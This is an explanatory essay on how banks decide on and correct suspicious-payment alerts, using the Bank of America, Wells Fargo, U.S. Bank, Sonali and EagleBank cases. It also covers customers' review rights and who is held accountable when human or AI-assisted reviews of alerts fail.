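A furniture importer has used the same British bank for 12 years. On Monday 2 March it receives £175,000 from four companies that have never paid it before. It then asks the bank to send £174,000 to a new supplier in Leeds. A monitoring rule raises an alert because the money is leaving on the day it arrived.

The model gives the payment a low score of 0.15 because the importer often makes payments of this size. The analyst is suspicious because the four payers share an address, none of them deals in furniture, and the supplier is only two months old. The relationship manager has visited the importer's warehouse. He says that the payers are new trade customers and that his client will lose a shipment if the bank delays the payment.

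The model, the analyst and the manager could all be right about the facts they have. The payment is a normal size for the importer, and the importer does sell furniture, but that doesn't explain why four companies at one address have suddenly paid it £175,000.

If the bank has not settled who decides, the payments team may rely on the low score and send the money that afternoon. The analyst, seeing that the money has gone, may write down the manager's explanation and close the alert, even though nobody has decided that the explanation was good enough.

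At a bank that assigns authority clearly, the analyst can escalate the alert despite its low score and hold the payment for the day, and the manager cannot release it. The payment is not due to reach the supplier until the end of Tuesday, so the nominated officer gives the manager until noon that day to produce the four customers' orders. If the orders are genuine and account for the money, the officer releases the payment. In that case, the manager's knowledge of the client has helped the officer decide, and the importer's payment is not delayed.

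If the manager sends only an email repeating what he said on Monday, the officer reports the importer on Tuesday afternoon and asks the NCA for a defence to make the payment. The manager must not tell his client about the report. If the NCA has not answered by the end of Thursday 12 March, the bank can pay without committing a money-laundering offence, but it can still refuse. Senior managers decide separately whether to keep the importer as a customer. They can consider its 12-year history, but they cannot withdraw the report.

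The answer would be different if the £175,000 were ordinary sales income and a criminal had impersonated the Leeds supplier. The importer would then be the victim, and a defence request would be inappropriate. The fraud team would have until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and tell the importer, and could hold the payment until the end of Friday 6 March, unless the importer had opted out of the rule. The score would be 0.15 in either case, so the bank needs a named person to decide by Tuesday which suspicion it is acting on.

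## When the flagged customer is innocent

Most customers who trigger a false alert never hear about it, because an analyst closes the alert and nothing happens to their account. Customers are harmed when the bank acts on a false alert by refusing a payment, freezing the account or ending the relationship. Someone who relies on one debit card may be unable to buy food that evening, while a large company can often draw on another account.

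### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards, and thieves emptied many of the cards. When a cardholder reported a withdrawal they had not made, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act required the bank to investigate. The *Consent Order* (2022) between the bank and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, describes these investigations. Until September 2020, staff could compare where the withdrawal was made with the customer's home and habits, look at footage from the cash machine and contact the customer.

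Claims surged that summer, and some came from criminals reporting thefts that had not happened. On 28 September the bank replaced the investigation with an automated filter. If a claim met any of three indicators, the bank refused the refund and froze the account.

The CFPB did not publish the indicators, but the US District Court for the Southern District of California described the first one in its *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), issued in a lawsuit by Californian cardholders. The indicator covered transactions made with a PIN that the customer said someone else had obtained, and every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal triggered it. The filter therefore flagged customers for the kind of theft they reported, whether or not it had happened, so honest victims of that kind of theft could not avoid being flagged.

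One of the plaintiffs, Lindsay McClure, said in a sworn declaration that she was about 127 miles from Los Angeles when someone withdrew $1,003 there with her card details on 30 November 2020. She filed her claim the next morning, and the bank told her a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. Its refusal letter was dated one day later. The only reason it gave was that "we believe the account or the claim have been the subject of fraud". Under the old procedure, an investigator could have compared the two locations in minutes.

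On 20 December a drive-through declined McClure's card, and she discovered that the bank had frozen her account. The bank refunded the $1,003 the day after she sued, but she could not use the refund for another two weeks because the account was still frozen. The freeze lasted 55 days, and the freezes on two other plaintiffs' accounts lasted 77 and 91 days.

A frozen account could not receive new benefits. The CFPB found that some customers fell behind on phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

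The bank also ran the filter on old claims, and took back refunds from Californians on more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid. One man had received $1,000 in the summer, with a letter confirming that the refund was permanent. When the bank reversed it in October, his balance went negative, and his next benefit payments went towards the debt. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

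### Nobody to appeal to

Cardholders could not report a theft online or at a branch, and from September to December 2020 they waited on average more than an hour to reach the bank's claims department. Until March 2021, Californians with a frozen account generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department instead of the bank. In August 2020 the state department answered and resolved only 1% of its calls. The bank had been in contact with the state department all summer but did not warn it about the filter.

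As the one exception, the bank would consider a hardship complaint itself if a politician, lawyer, legal aid group or journalist brought it to the bank's executives. This got some people out of desperate situations, but it made a customer's chances depend on their connections.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts" and called this "unmanageable" at such volumes. The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that it considered wrongly refused on the filter's result alone. At half an hour each, reviewing those claims over the filter's eight months would have taken about 94 analysts. The bank would also have had to review the fraudulent claims, whose number is not public. If the filter caught three times as many claims in total, the bank would have needed about 280 analysts. Hiring and training that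 many people in a pandemic would have been hard, but the bank had $2.5 trillion in assets.

Bank of America paid $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC (OCC, 2022). It also had to refund the claims it had wrongly refused, pay each affected customer a lump sum for the time without access to their money, and let customers with larger losses apply for more. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB estimated this compensation at hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. According to Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026), the OCC ended its order in June 2026.

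In the cardholders' continuing lawsuit, the bank argues that it has fully compensated them and that the group suing includes criminals, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. California's auditor did put fraudulent unemployment claims at nearly $10.4 billion by January 2021, but such fraud is a reason to separate victims from criminals, which the filter's first indicator could not do. In August 2026 a judge refused most of the bank's request to end the case without a trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). More than 100,000 Californians can now seek triple and punitive damages. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon, quotes the judge as finding "genuine issues of fact" about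 whether the bank acted with malice or oppression, which a trial will have to settle.

### Wells Fargo's account freezes

Wells Fargo used an automated system to detect fraudulent deposits. From at least 2011 until October 2016, when the bank believed that a customer had made one, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance.

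The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Wells Fargo describes a system that picked out suspect accounts "for employee review", although the CFPB's press release blamed "a faulty automated filter". The order does not explain how the system judged a deposit or how well employees checked its results. The CFPB found that the bank acted unfairly by freezing everything when a smaller restriction would have been enough.

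If a customer with $2,400 in the bank deposits a suspicious $900 cheque, the bank can hold the $900 and leave the $2,400 available, which limits the harm if the customer is innocent. A full freeze blocks access to all $3,300. If a freeze is the only option, even an employee who reviews the case carefully may do great harm.

Wells Fargo agreed to pay over $160 million to more than one million customers affected by account freezes, or about $160 each on average, with a minimum of $150. Its $1.7 billion penalty, which news reports often mention in connection with the freezes, also covered years of misconduct in car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees. The order, which expired by December 2025 at the latest, required the bank to use a restriction short of a full freeze where this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

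### What the bank may tell the customer

Unlike Bank of America's cardholders, who knew which withdrawal was in dispute, a customer suspected of money laundering may not know what the bank is worried about. The bank is not allowed to disclose a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists. The secrecy is there for good reason, because a warning could help a criminal move money or destroy evidence, and could endanger the employees who reported the suspicion.

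Banks have often treated this prohibition as a reason to explain almost nothing. *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, calls banks' communications with customers in these cases "typically minimalist". When the banking regulators asked for ideas on reducing payment fraud in 2025, respondents wanted to know what a bank could safely tell a customer.

In FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued on 2 September, five agencies explained what banks may tell customers about suspicious activity. A suspicious activity report is confidential, but the facts, transactions and documents behind it are not. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions. It may also tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected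 fraud or other suspicious activity. It may do both even if a knowledgeable customer could guess from the facts that the bank has filed a report.

The café owner's bank could therefore write that it is closing the account because of nine cash deposits just under $10,000, list them, and ask where the money came from. It could not add that it has reported the owner. It should also avoid reassuring other customers that it has not reported them, because anyone who didn't get that reassurance could then infer that they had been reported. The safest policy is to tell every customer that the bank does not discuss whether it files reports.

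The statement does not change the law or oblige a bank to explain anything. Morrison Foerster read it as a signal that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. That may help, but a cautious bank can still send a two-line letter. Explanations can also help guilty customers, because a launderer who learns which deposits looked suspicious may arrange later ones to avoid detection. Banks can reduce this risk by discussing the transactions without disclosing the rule or threshold that flagged them.

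### Rights to a human review

The strongest US protection for Bank of America's cardholders came from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer, but it can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally refunds the money within those ten days. It must refund the loss unless it can show that the customer authorised the transfer or is otherwise liable. These rules cover disputed transfers, so they do not give the café owner a right to contest an account closure.

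European law regulates the decision itself, whether or not a payment is in dispute. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Freezing someone's only source of income would surely qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

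In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A lender then decided whether to lend. The court held that the calculation itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Although the case was about credit, the same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that analysts almost always follow.

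The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is more specific. From 10 July 2027, its Article 76 will allow banks to make decisions by automated means, including AI, on three conditions:

- the system may use only data that the bank collected through its customer checks under the regulation;
- a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse a one-off transaction or change the level of checks on a customer needs "meaningful human intervention";
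- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report.

The second condition would require human intervention if an AI agent ended the café's account, but not if it only closed an alert, because closing an alert is not one of the listed decisions. The regulation does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether a two-minute review of the agent's summary would be enough.

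The EU's AI Act gives these customers little extra protection. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings extra duties and a right to an explanation, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Someone refused a loan by an AI system can therefore have more rights under the Act than someone whose account is frozen by one. The exemption does not affect customers' rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

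In Britain, if a customer signed their contract on or after 28 April 2026, a bank closing their account must give 90 days' notice, rather than two months, and a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation. Older contracts are not covered. Exceptions apply where the bank suspects serious crime or where giving an explanation would be unlawful, for instance because it would reveal a money-laundering report. Innocent customers under suspicion are among those most likely to need an explanation, but these exceptions make them less likely than most to get one.

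A Brazilian institution can mark a customer as a suspected fraudster in a shared directory, and must then reject all of that person's instant payments, incoming or outgoing, except refunds. Other institutions can see the mark, which lasts five years. Zeimarani and colleagues explain that, under a central bank resolution of 18 September 2026, the institution that made the mark is responsible for it and must give a customer who contests it a decision within seven days. Seven days is a long time to go without instant payments, but without a deadline a mistake could last for years.

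None of these laws would give the café owner everything an innocent customer needs. Article 22 provides for a human review but, unlike Brazil's resolution, sets no short deadline for finishing it. The American statement permits an explanation but doesn't require one. A bank that wants to correct its mistakes reliably has to set up most of the process itself.

### A workable correction process

Take the customer with $2,400 in the bank and a suspicious $900 cheque. A reasonable timetable, stricter than the law generally requires, might look like this:

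| Deadline | What the bank does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Holds the $900, leaves the $2,400 available, and tells the customer what is on hold and what evidence would help | Fraud analyst |
| Two business days after the customer objects | Lifts the hold, or keeps it and explains why in writing | A reviewer who took no part in the first decision |
| Five business days after the hold began | Releases the $900 or returns the cheque | Fraud manager |
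| One business day after finding a mistake | Restores the money, refunds any fees the hold caused and removes fraud markers | The reviewer |

Partial access matters most because it protects the customer even while the bank is still wrong. If the bank cannot isolate the suspicious money, it could at least let the customer receive wages or benefits and spend a limited amount each week. The bank has to confirm the customer's identity first, because a thief who has taken over the account could otherwise spend that money. If British banks suspect that the money itself is criminal, they can release only small sums without a defence.

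The reviewer should examine the evidence before seeing why the first analyst or the filter flagged the account. A court imposed a similar rule in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021). The injunction, whose wording the two sides had submitted, barred the bank from considering the filter's result at all when it investigated a claim. The bank also had to run a staffed 24-hour phone line and give customers a written explanation of its investigation if it refused their claim, according to Spicer (2021). The reviewer also needs the power to lift the hold without the first analyst's consent, or the appeal will achieve little.

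A time limit works only if missing it has a consequence. If no one has decided in time, the bank should release the money unless a named manager records a reason to keep it. Criminals could exploit this by filing hundreds of appeals at once and waiting for the deadline, and the false claims at Bank of America show that this is a realistic risk. The bank can guard against it by checking identity in person and grouping appeals that share a device or address, so that one investigator sees them together. It should not make the phone queue longer, because organised criminals may be able to wait longer than a customer who is about to be evicted.

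Staffing appeals need not be expensive. Suppose a bank restricts 1,000 accounts a month and 400 customers appeal. At 45 minutes per appeal, reviewing them takes 300 hours a month, which is the work of two and a half analysts.

Appeal results should also go back to the people who maintain the model, but they can miss innocent customers who never appealed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flagged customers appeal and reviewers clear 320. If the bank labels the other 680 accounts as fraud, it may mislabel innocent people who gave up on the phone. To estimate how many, the bank can investigate a random 100 of the 600 customers who didn't appeal. If 50 are innocent, then about 300 of the 600 probably are. The bank was therefore wrong about roughly 620 accounts, almost twice the 320 found through appeals, and a model trained on the original labels would learn to flag more people like those 300.

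Training data should therefore distinguish investigated accounts from those whose owners merely stayed silent. It should also record how strong the evidence was, since a skilled fraudster may win an appeal.

If the reviewers find that a rule itself is flawed, the bank should suspend it and reopen every case decided under it, including those of customers who never complained. Bank of America had the records to find the 11,000 claims whose refunds it had reversed, so it did not need to wait for each customer to call.

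## Who answers when a review fails

Several people usually contribute to a failed review, including whoever chose the alert threshold, whoever decided how many analysts to hire, and the analyst who closed the alert. Regulators rarely work out how much each was to blame. They nearly always penalise the bank, and occasionally an executive or compliance officer as well, but very rarely anyone more junior.

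### Penalties on banks

In its October 2026 settlement, Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully broken the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN explains in the order that, in civil cases, the government can prove wilfulness by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness. It need not show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. The same standard applies to individuals, whom FinCEN can also fine.

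Bank of America's late or missing reports covered suspicious transactions worth over $5 billion, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), a republished Treasury release. The bank must now work with an outside firm to find transactions it missed, and accept an independent review of its monitoring. The OCC also imposed a $750 million penalty, but MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports that FinCEN credited this sum towards its own $1.2 billion penalty, so adding the two would overstate the total.

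*Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, by Akiva, reports that Treasury found the bank had put revenue ahead of compliance resources and that key compliance staff lacked training. Specific managers must have made those budget decisions, but the release does not name anyone responsible. The bank said the penalties would reduce its quarterly profit by about 17 cents a share, so the shareholders paid for them.

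An earlier OCC order against the same bank, from December 2024, came closer to identifying individuals. It listed the bank's BSA officer and staffing among the areas with unsafe or unsound practices, but it was still addressed to the bank. In Britain, the FCA's large fines of 2025 were also against firms: £44 million for Nationwide, £42 million for Barclays and £21 million for Monzo, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

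### Executives who had been warned

In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. The bank had capped the number of alerts to match its staffing. Two subordinates had told LaFontaine that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and staff had written in memos that the anti-money-laundering team was "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had also warned the bank several times.

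LaFontaine was senior enough to do something about the caps, and the memos made it hard for him to argue that he had not known. But his penalty came six years after the last caps ended and was less than a thousandth of the roughly $600 million that the bank's parent had agreed to pay.

At EagleBank, a US bank, the chief executive and the chief credit officer repeatedly stopped compliance staff from closing the accounts of some favoured clients who were running a cheque-kiting scheme, according to the Justice Department's account in Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). Cheque kiting exploits the delay in clearing cheques to spend money that is not in the account. In June 2026 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute the bank, which paid about $9.7 million. Regulators had earlier fined the former chief executive $521,000 for weak controls over insider lending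 and third-party risk, not for overruling compliance staff.

The FCA has banned Kasim Garipoglu, the owner and former chief executive of an online trading firm, from working in British financial services. It found that he undermined money-laundering controls and repeatedly overruled people who told him his instructions were illegal. He did this until December 2022.

The best-known case involving an individual in 2025 was that of Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whom President Trump pardoned in October. Zhao had served four months in prison in 2024 after admitting that he failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme.

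### Officers in charge of compliance

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Fraudsters were persuading victims to send money through MoneyGram, and some of the outlets handling the transfers took part in the fraud. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, who argued that only the company could be liable for failures in its anti-money-laundering programme. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2016. The following year Haider settled for $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

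In the settlement, Haider admitted that he had not cut off particular outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit. He also admitted organising the programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's information about outlets. A MoneyGram analyst could therefore have reviewed a transfer carefully and still missed the fraud.

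Steven Smith, the money laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank (UK), had less control over his circumstances. He had held the job since February 2011 and was responsible for the daily operation and effectiveness of the bank's controls, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA fines bank £3.2m over anti-money laundering failings*. In October 2016 he settled early with the FCA. The FCA fined him £17,900 and banned him from compliance oversight and the reporting officer's role, according to its *Final Notice* (2016). It also fined the bank £3,250,600 and barred it from taking deposits from new customers for 168 days.

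The FCA then found that Smith's chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, had failed to oversee and "adequately resource" the reporting officer's function, in the words of its announcement. In 2018 it decided to fine him £76,400, but he challenged the decision and the case stalled. By then he lived in Bangladesh and the FCA saw no prospect of collecting the money, so it publicly censured him instead, according to MoneyAge's *FCA issues final notice to former bank CEO for money laundering failings*.

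Smith was therefore fined for failures in a department that, by the regulator's own account, his chief executive had not given enough resources. Smith was still partly to blame, because an officer with too few staff can tell the board that the controls are not working. The FCA also meant the chief executive to pay over four times as much as Smith, but he paid nothing because he was beyond the regulator's reach.

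### Analysts, model teams and vendors

Analysts rarely face public penalties for a poor review. The FCA prosecuted NatWest, not the reviewers who closed the alerts on Fowler Oldfield. Canaccord dismissed two employees, but they had falsified records, which is much worse than misjudging an alert. Analysts are more likely to face a bad appraisal, retraining or dismissal. Banks do not publish figures on these outcomes, so outsiders do not know how often analysts are blamed for failures caused by a shortage of staff or data.

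The public case closest to a failure by a model team is that of Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York lender that processes payments for financial technology companies. Its business had grown quickly since 2020. In April 2026 the OCC criticised the bank for letting an automated triage system close "a very high percentage" of its alerts (quoted in Willkie, 2026), including some that people should have investigated. It is unclear whether the system used fixed rules or machine learning.

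The OCC also found that the bank had too few compliance staff and weak independent testing. It ordered the bank to hire outside consultants, one of whom will re-examine transactions that the system closed automatically, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. The order was against the bank, whether the person who configured the system made a serious mistake or followed an instruction to reduce the number of alerts.

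Vendors are even harder for the regulator to reach. A bank keeps its legal duties when it buys software. The FCA has stressed that firms remain accountable when they rely on outside providers, according to RegTech Analyst's *Lessons from FCA's crackdown on financial crime*. The US banking agencies took the same position in their 2023 guidance on third parties. U.S. Bank followed its vendor's advice when it fixed the monthly number of alerts, but was still held responsible for the result.

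Even using its parent company's software does not protect a firm from penalties. Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, left a known flaw in the parent's monitoring software uncorrected for years and failed to file hundreds of suspicious activity reports. In June 2026, it agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $7.5 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

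A bank can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap damages, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year for an AI agent, and a flaw in the agent leads to $50 million in penalties and repair costs. If damages are capped at a year's fees, the bank would bear at least $48 million. It might do better to negotiate for terms that prevent the loss, such as access to the agent's logs, the right to run its own test cases, and notice before the vendor replaces the underlying model.

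### Is there an accountability gap?

An accountability gap exists when no one answers for a decision, or when those who answer for it lack the power, information or resources to make it well. There are good arguments that banks have no such gap, because the bank itself is always liable.

A regulator can penalise a bank without finding one person who caused the failure, and often no one person did. Each reviewer at NatWest saw only part of the Fowler Oldfield case, and no single alert closure explains how the company deposited £264 million in cash. The bank controlled the software, the staffing and access to the customer's file. If a bank were penalised only when someone could prove an individual's fault, it could avoid penalties by dividing the work into small enough pieces.

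Penalties can also be large enough that a bank should expect to lose money by under-staffing. Suppose a bank saves $60 million by going without 100 investigators for five years, at $120,000 each a year. If it risks a $600 million penalty, about what U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay, it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

The weakness of this argument is that a manager, not the bank as a whole, decides how many investigators to hire. Hiring fewer improves that manager's budget this year, while the penalty may arrive after the manager has left, and shareholders will pay it. Some firms have failed to change even after a penalty. The $125 million UBS case rested largely on changes the firm had not made since its 2018 settlement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026). Merrill Lynch's case was its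 third of this kind since 2017, and Community Federal's OCC action was its second since 2020. These firms are not a fair sample, because they exclude any firm that learned from its first penalty, but they do show that fining the firm is sometimes not enough.

Critics of corporate fines conclude that regulators should pursue the people who made the decisions. EagleBank is a strong example for them because its executives had the power to close the accounts and refused when compliance staff told them to, and the bank paid for their refusal. The LaFontaine and Haider cases show that US law already allows personal penalties, so regulators could use them more often without new legislation.

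However, personal penalties can fall on the wrong person. The compliance officer's name is on the programme and the reports, while a budget decision may leave no record outside the finance department. An officer who fears a personal fine may also file reports on customers who are probably innocent, and qualified people may refuse the job. Executives could respond by making sure nobody sends them warnings. Wilful blindness still counts as wilfulness, but it would be much harder to prove without memos like those sent to LaFontaine.

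These problems are good reasons to aim personal penalties at the people who control budgets, thresholds and staffing, particularly those who ignored a written warning. Subordinates also need somewhere to take a warning that their superiors ignore. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules for a whistleblower programme that would pay up to 30% of the sanctions collected in cases above $1 million. Gibson Dunn notes that compliance and audit staff could qualify after a 120-day wait, which gives the employer time to act first. An award on the $70 million that U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay under its FinCEN settlement could have reached $21 million, more than 46 times LaFontaine's fine.

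Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who supervise machines to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, while the technology's reputation survives. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

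Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable while shifting responsibility from the institution that adopted it to its front-line staff. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the oversight works.

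The draft-and-approve arrangement described earlier shows how this could happen in a bank. If six analysts approve the agent's 80 wrong closures a month, and 60 of the summaries omit the decisive fact, each analyst approves about ten wrong closures that they could not have caught from the summary, however carefully they read it. A manager who later checks the records will find that analyst named as the approver of all ten.

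This is arguably a reason to give reviewers time and access to the records, not to abandon human review. Green also wrote about governments, and there is little public evidence that analysts at banks absorb most of the blame. Regulators have penalised banks, executives and compliance officers instead. The crumple zone idea is therefore more convincing as a warning about AI approvals than as a description of past bank cases, although internal discipline could look quite different from the public record.

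The bank nearly always has the power to prevent a failure, and it answers for the failures that regulators discover. Among the people inside the bank, there is sometimes a gap between power and accountability. EagleBank's compliance staff could not close accounts they knew were being used for fraud, and Sonali's reporting officer answered for a function that someone else had left short of resources. There was no such gap in LaFontaine's case, because he had both the warnings and the power to act on them. These cases are few and most were settled, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

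### A higher bar for enforcement in the United States

Most failed reviews never lead to a public case, and FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would probably make such cases rarer. The proposal would distinguish "establishing" a programme from "maintaining" it. A bank establishes its programme by naming a compliance officer and designing suitable controls, independent testing and training. It maintains the programme by carrying it out in all material respects.

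If a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness.

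The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. Comments had closed on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster.

The case for the change is that if a bank expects a penalty for every small lapse, its analysts will spend their time on paperwork and on reports filed mainly to protect the bank. Even good analysts miss some launderers, so one wrongly closed alert is weak evidence of whether a bank takes its duties seriously. A regulator that concentrates on large failures might also get more useful reports.

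It is hard to decide which failures are systemic, and FinCEN's fact sheet sets no numerical limit. An AI agent that wrongly closes 80 true alerts a month makes 960 such errors a year. If more than 99.5% of its closures are right, a bank could call these errors isolated, but they are clearly systemic if they all come from one faulty instruction. The same number of mistakes made by 87 analysts for different reasons would look more like bad luck, even if all the analysts had too little time. A bank that never tests its closures may not know that its errors follow a pattern.

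Gibson Dunn also quotes the proposal as saying that it "does not contemplate regulatory second-guessing" of a bank's reasonable decisions about resources. FinCEN could probably still have acted against U.S. Bank under such a rule, since the caps lasted for years and affected the whole monitoring system. But the bank could have argued that 32 investigators were a reasonable allocation, and the regulator would have had to show why they were not. The bank's own below-threshold tests would have helped the regulator a great deal in showing this.

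The proposed enforcement policy is about banks, and its effect on cases against individuals is unclear. But it may be harder to penalise an executive for a failure that regulators no longer pursue against the bank.

An international evaluation published on 1 December 2026 gives some support to the system that the proposal would change. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards on money laundering, described the US system as "mature and highly capable" and counted supervision of the core financial sector among its strengths. It rated the United States as highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven measures (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*).

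However, FATF (2026) assessed the system as it stood during a visit in March, before FinCEN made its proposal. Its favourable view of bank supervision is therefore not evidence that supervision will work as well with a higher bar for enforcement. If anything, those who want the change should have to justify it, because the assessors thought this part of the system was working.

FATF gave its lowest rating to the supervision of non-financial businesses and to the transparency of company ownership. Lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents remain outside comprehensive anti-money-laundering rules, and state company registries generally do not record who really owns a company. An investigator reviewing an alert may therefore be unable to establish reliably who is behind a shell company, no matter how much time and authority the bank provides.

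### Senior managers and AI in Britain

Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, can link a bank's failure to a particular executive. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

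Those steps are less clear when the decisions come from an AI system that the manager does not understand in detail. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI they are accountable for.

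The FCA had said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI because existing rules, including the senior managers regime, already applied. Later in January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services. The review is broader than the practical guidance the committee wanted.

The existing law can cover AI, as the FCA says, but without guidance a manager has to guess how much checking is enough. Suppose two banks use the same agent, which misses 10% of true alerts. One manager has staff run planted cases through the agent every quarter, reads the results and restricts the agent when the results get worse. The other relies on the vendor's accuracy figure. Both banks miss the same share of true alerts, but the first manager would have a much better defence. Guidance could specify whether quarterly tests are enough, whether the manager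 must see the miss rate, and who should design the test cases.

### Four questions about one failed review

A bank can work out who was responsible for a failure without waiting for a regulator. For each decision that contributed to the failure, it can name the person who made it and ask whether they had the authority to decide differently, enough time, and the relevant information or an easy way to get it. It can also check whether there is a record of what they decided and why.

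Suppose an AI agent reviews the café alert and proposes to close it. Its summary mentions the nine cash deposits and last year's closed alert but omits the $70,000 in wires abroad. An analyst with a two-minute limit approves the closure. A year later the police arrest the owner for money laundering, and the bank reconstructs what happened:

| Decision | Person responsible | Authority | Information | Time | Record |
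|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the closure | Analyst | Yes, could reject the draft | No, the summary omitted the wires | No, two minutes | Approval click, no reason |
| Release the summary tool | Head of the model team | Partly, could change the tool but not the launch date | Yes, tests had shown missing wires | No, one week to fix it | Test report |
| Check closed alerts | Quality manager | Partly, chose the sample but not its size | No, checkers saw only the same summaries | Yes | List of checks passed |
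| Oversee the programme | AML officer | Partly, could object but not delay the launch or hire staff | Yes, had read the test report | Yes | Memo asking for a delay and 20 more analysts |
| Set the launch date and the two-minute limit | Chief operating officer | Yes | Yes, had received the report and the memo | Yes, one month | Email refusing both requests |

Only the chief operating officer gets a full "yes" on the first three questions, and the email proves it. The bank remains liable to the regulator, but inside the bank the chief operating officer should answer for this failure before the analyst.

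The others may still be responsible. When an answer is "no", the bank should ask who could have supplied what was missing, and whether the person asked for it. The quality manager had time to notice that the checkers never opened the underlying transactions, and could have asked for access. The AML officer could have taken the memo to the board after the refusal, and is partly responsible if they stayed silent.

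If the analyst had had 25 minutes and full access to the account, and had still closed the alert with the note "cash business", the analyst would be the right person to ask. Even so, one missed launderer is weak evidence of bad work. In the earlier bell-curve example, an analyst who weighed the evidence as well as possible still closed 29% of true alerts. The manager should therefore check whether the analyst opened and considered the wires, and not judge the review only by the arrest that followed.

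The record matters most when a senior person refuses a request. If the chief operating officer had refused by telephone, the file would contain a test report, an unanswered memo and the analyst's approval, but no record of the refusal. A bank can prevent this by requiring anyone who turns down a request for staff, time or a delay to put the refusal and the reason in writing.
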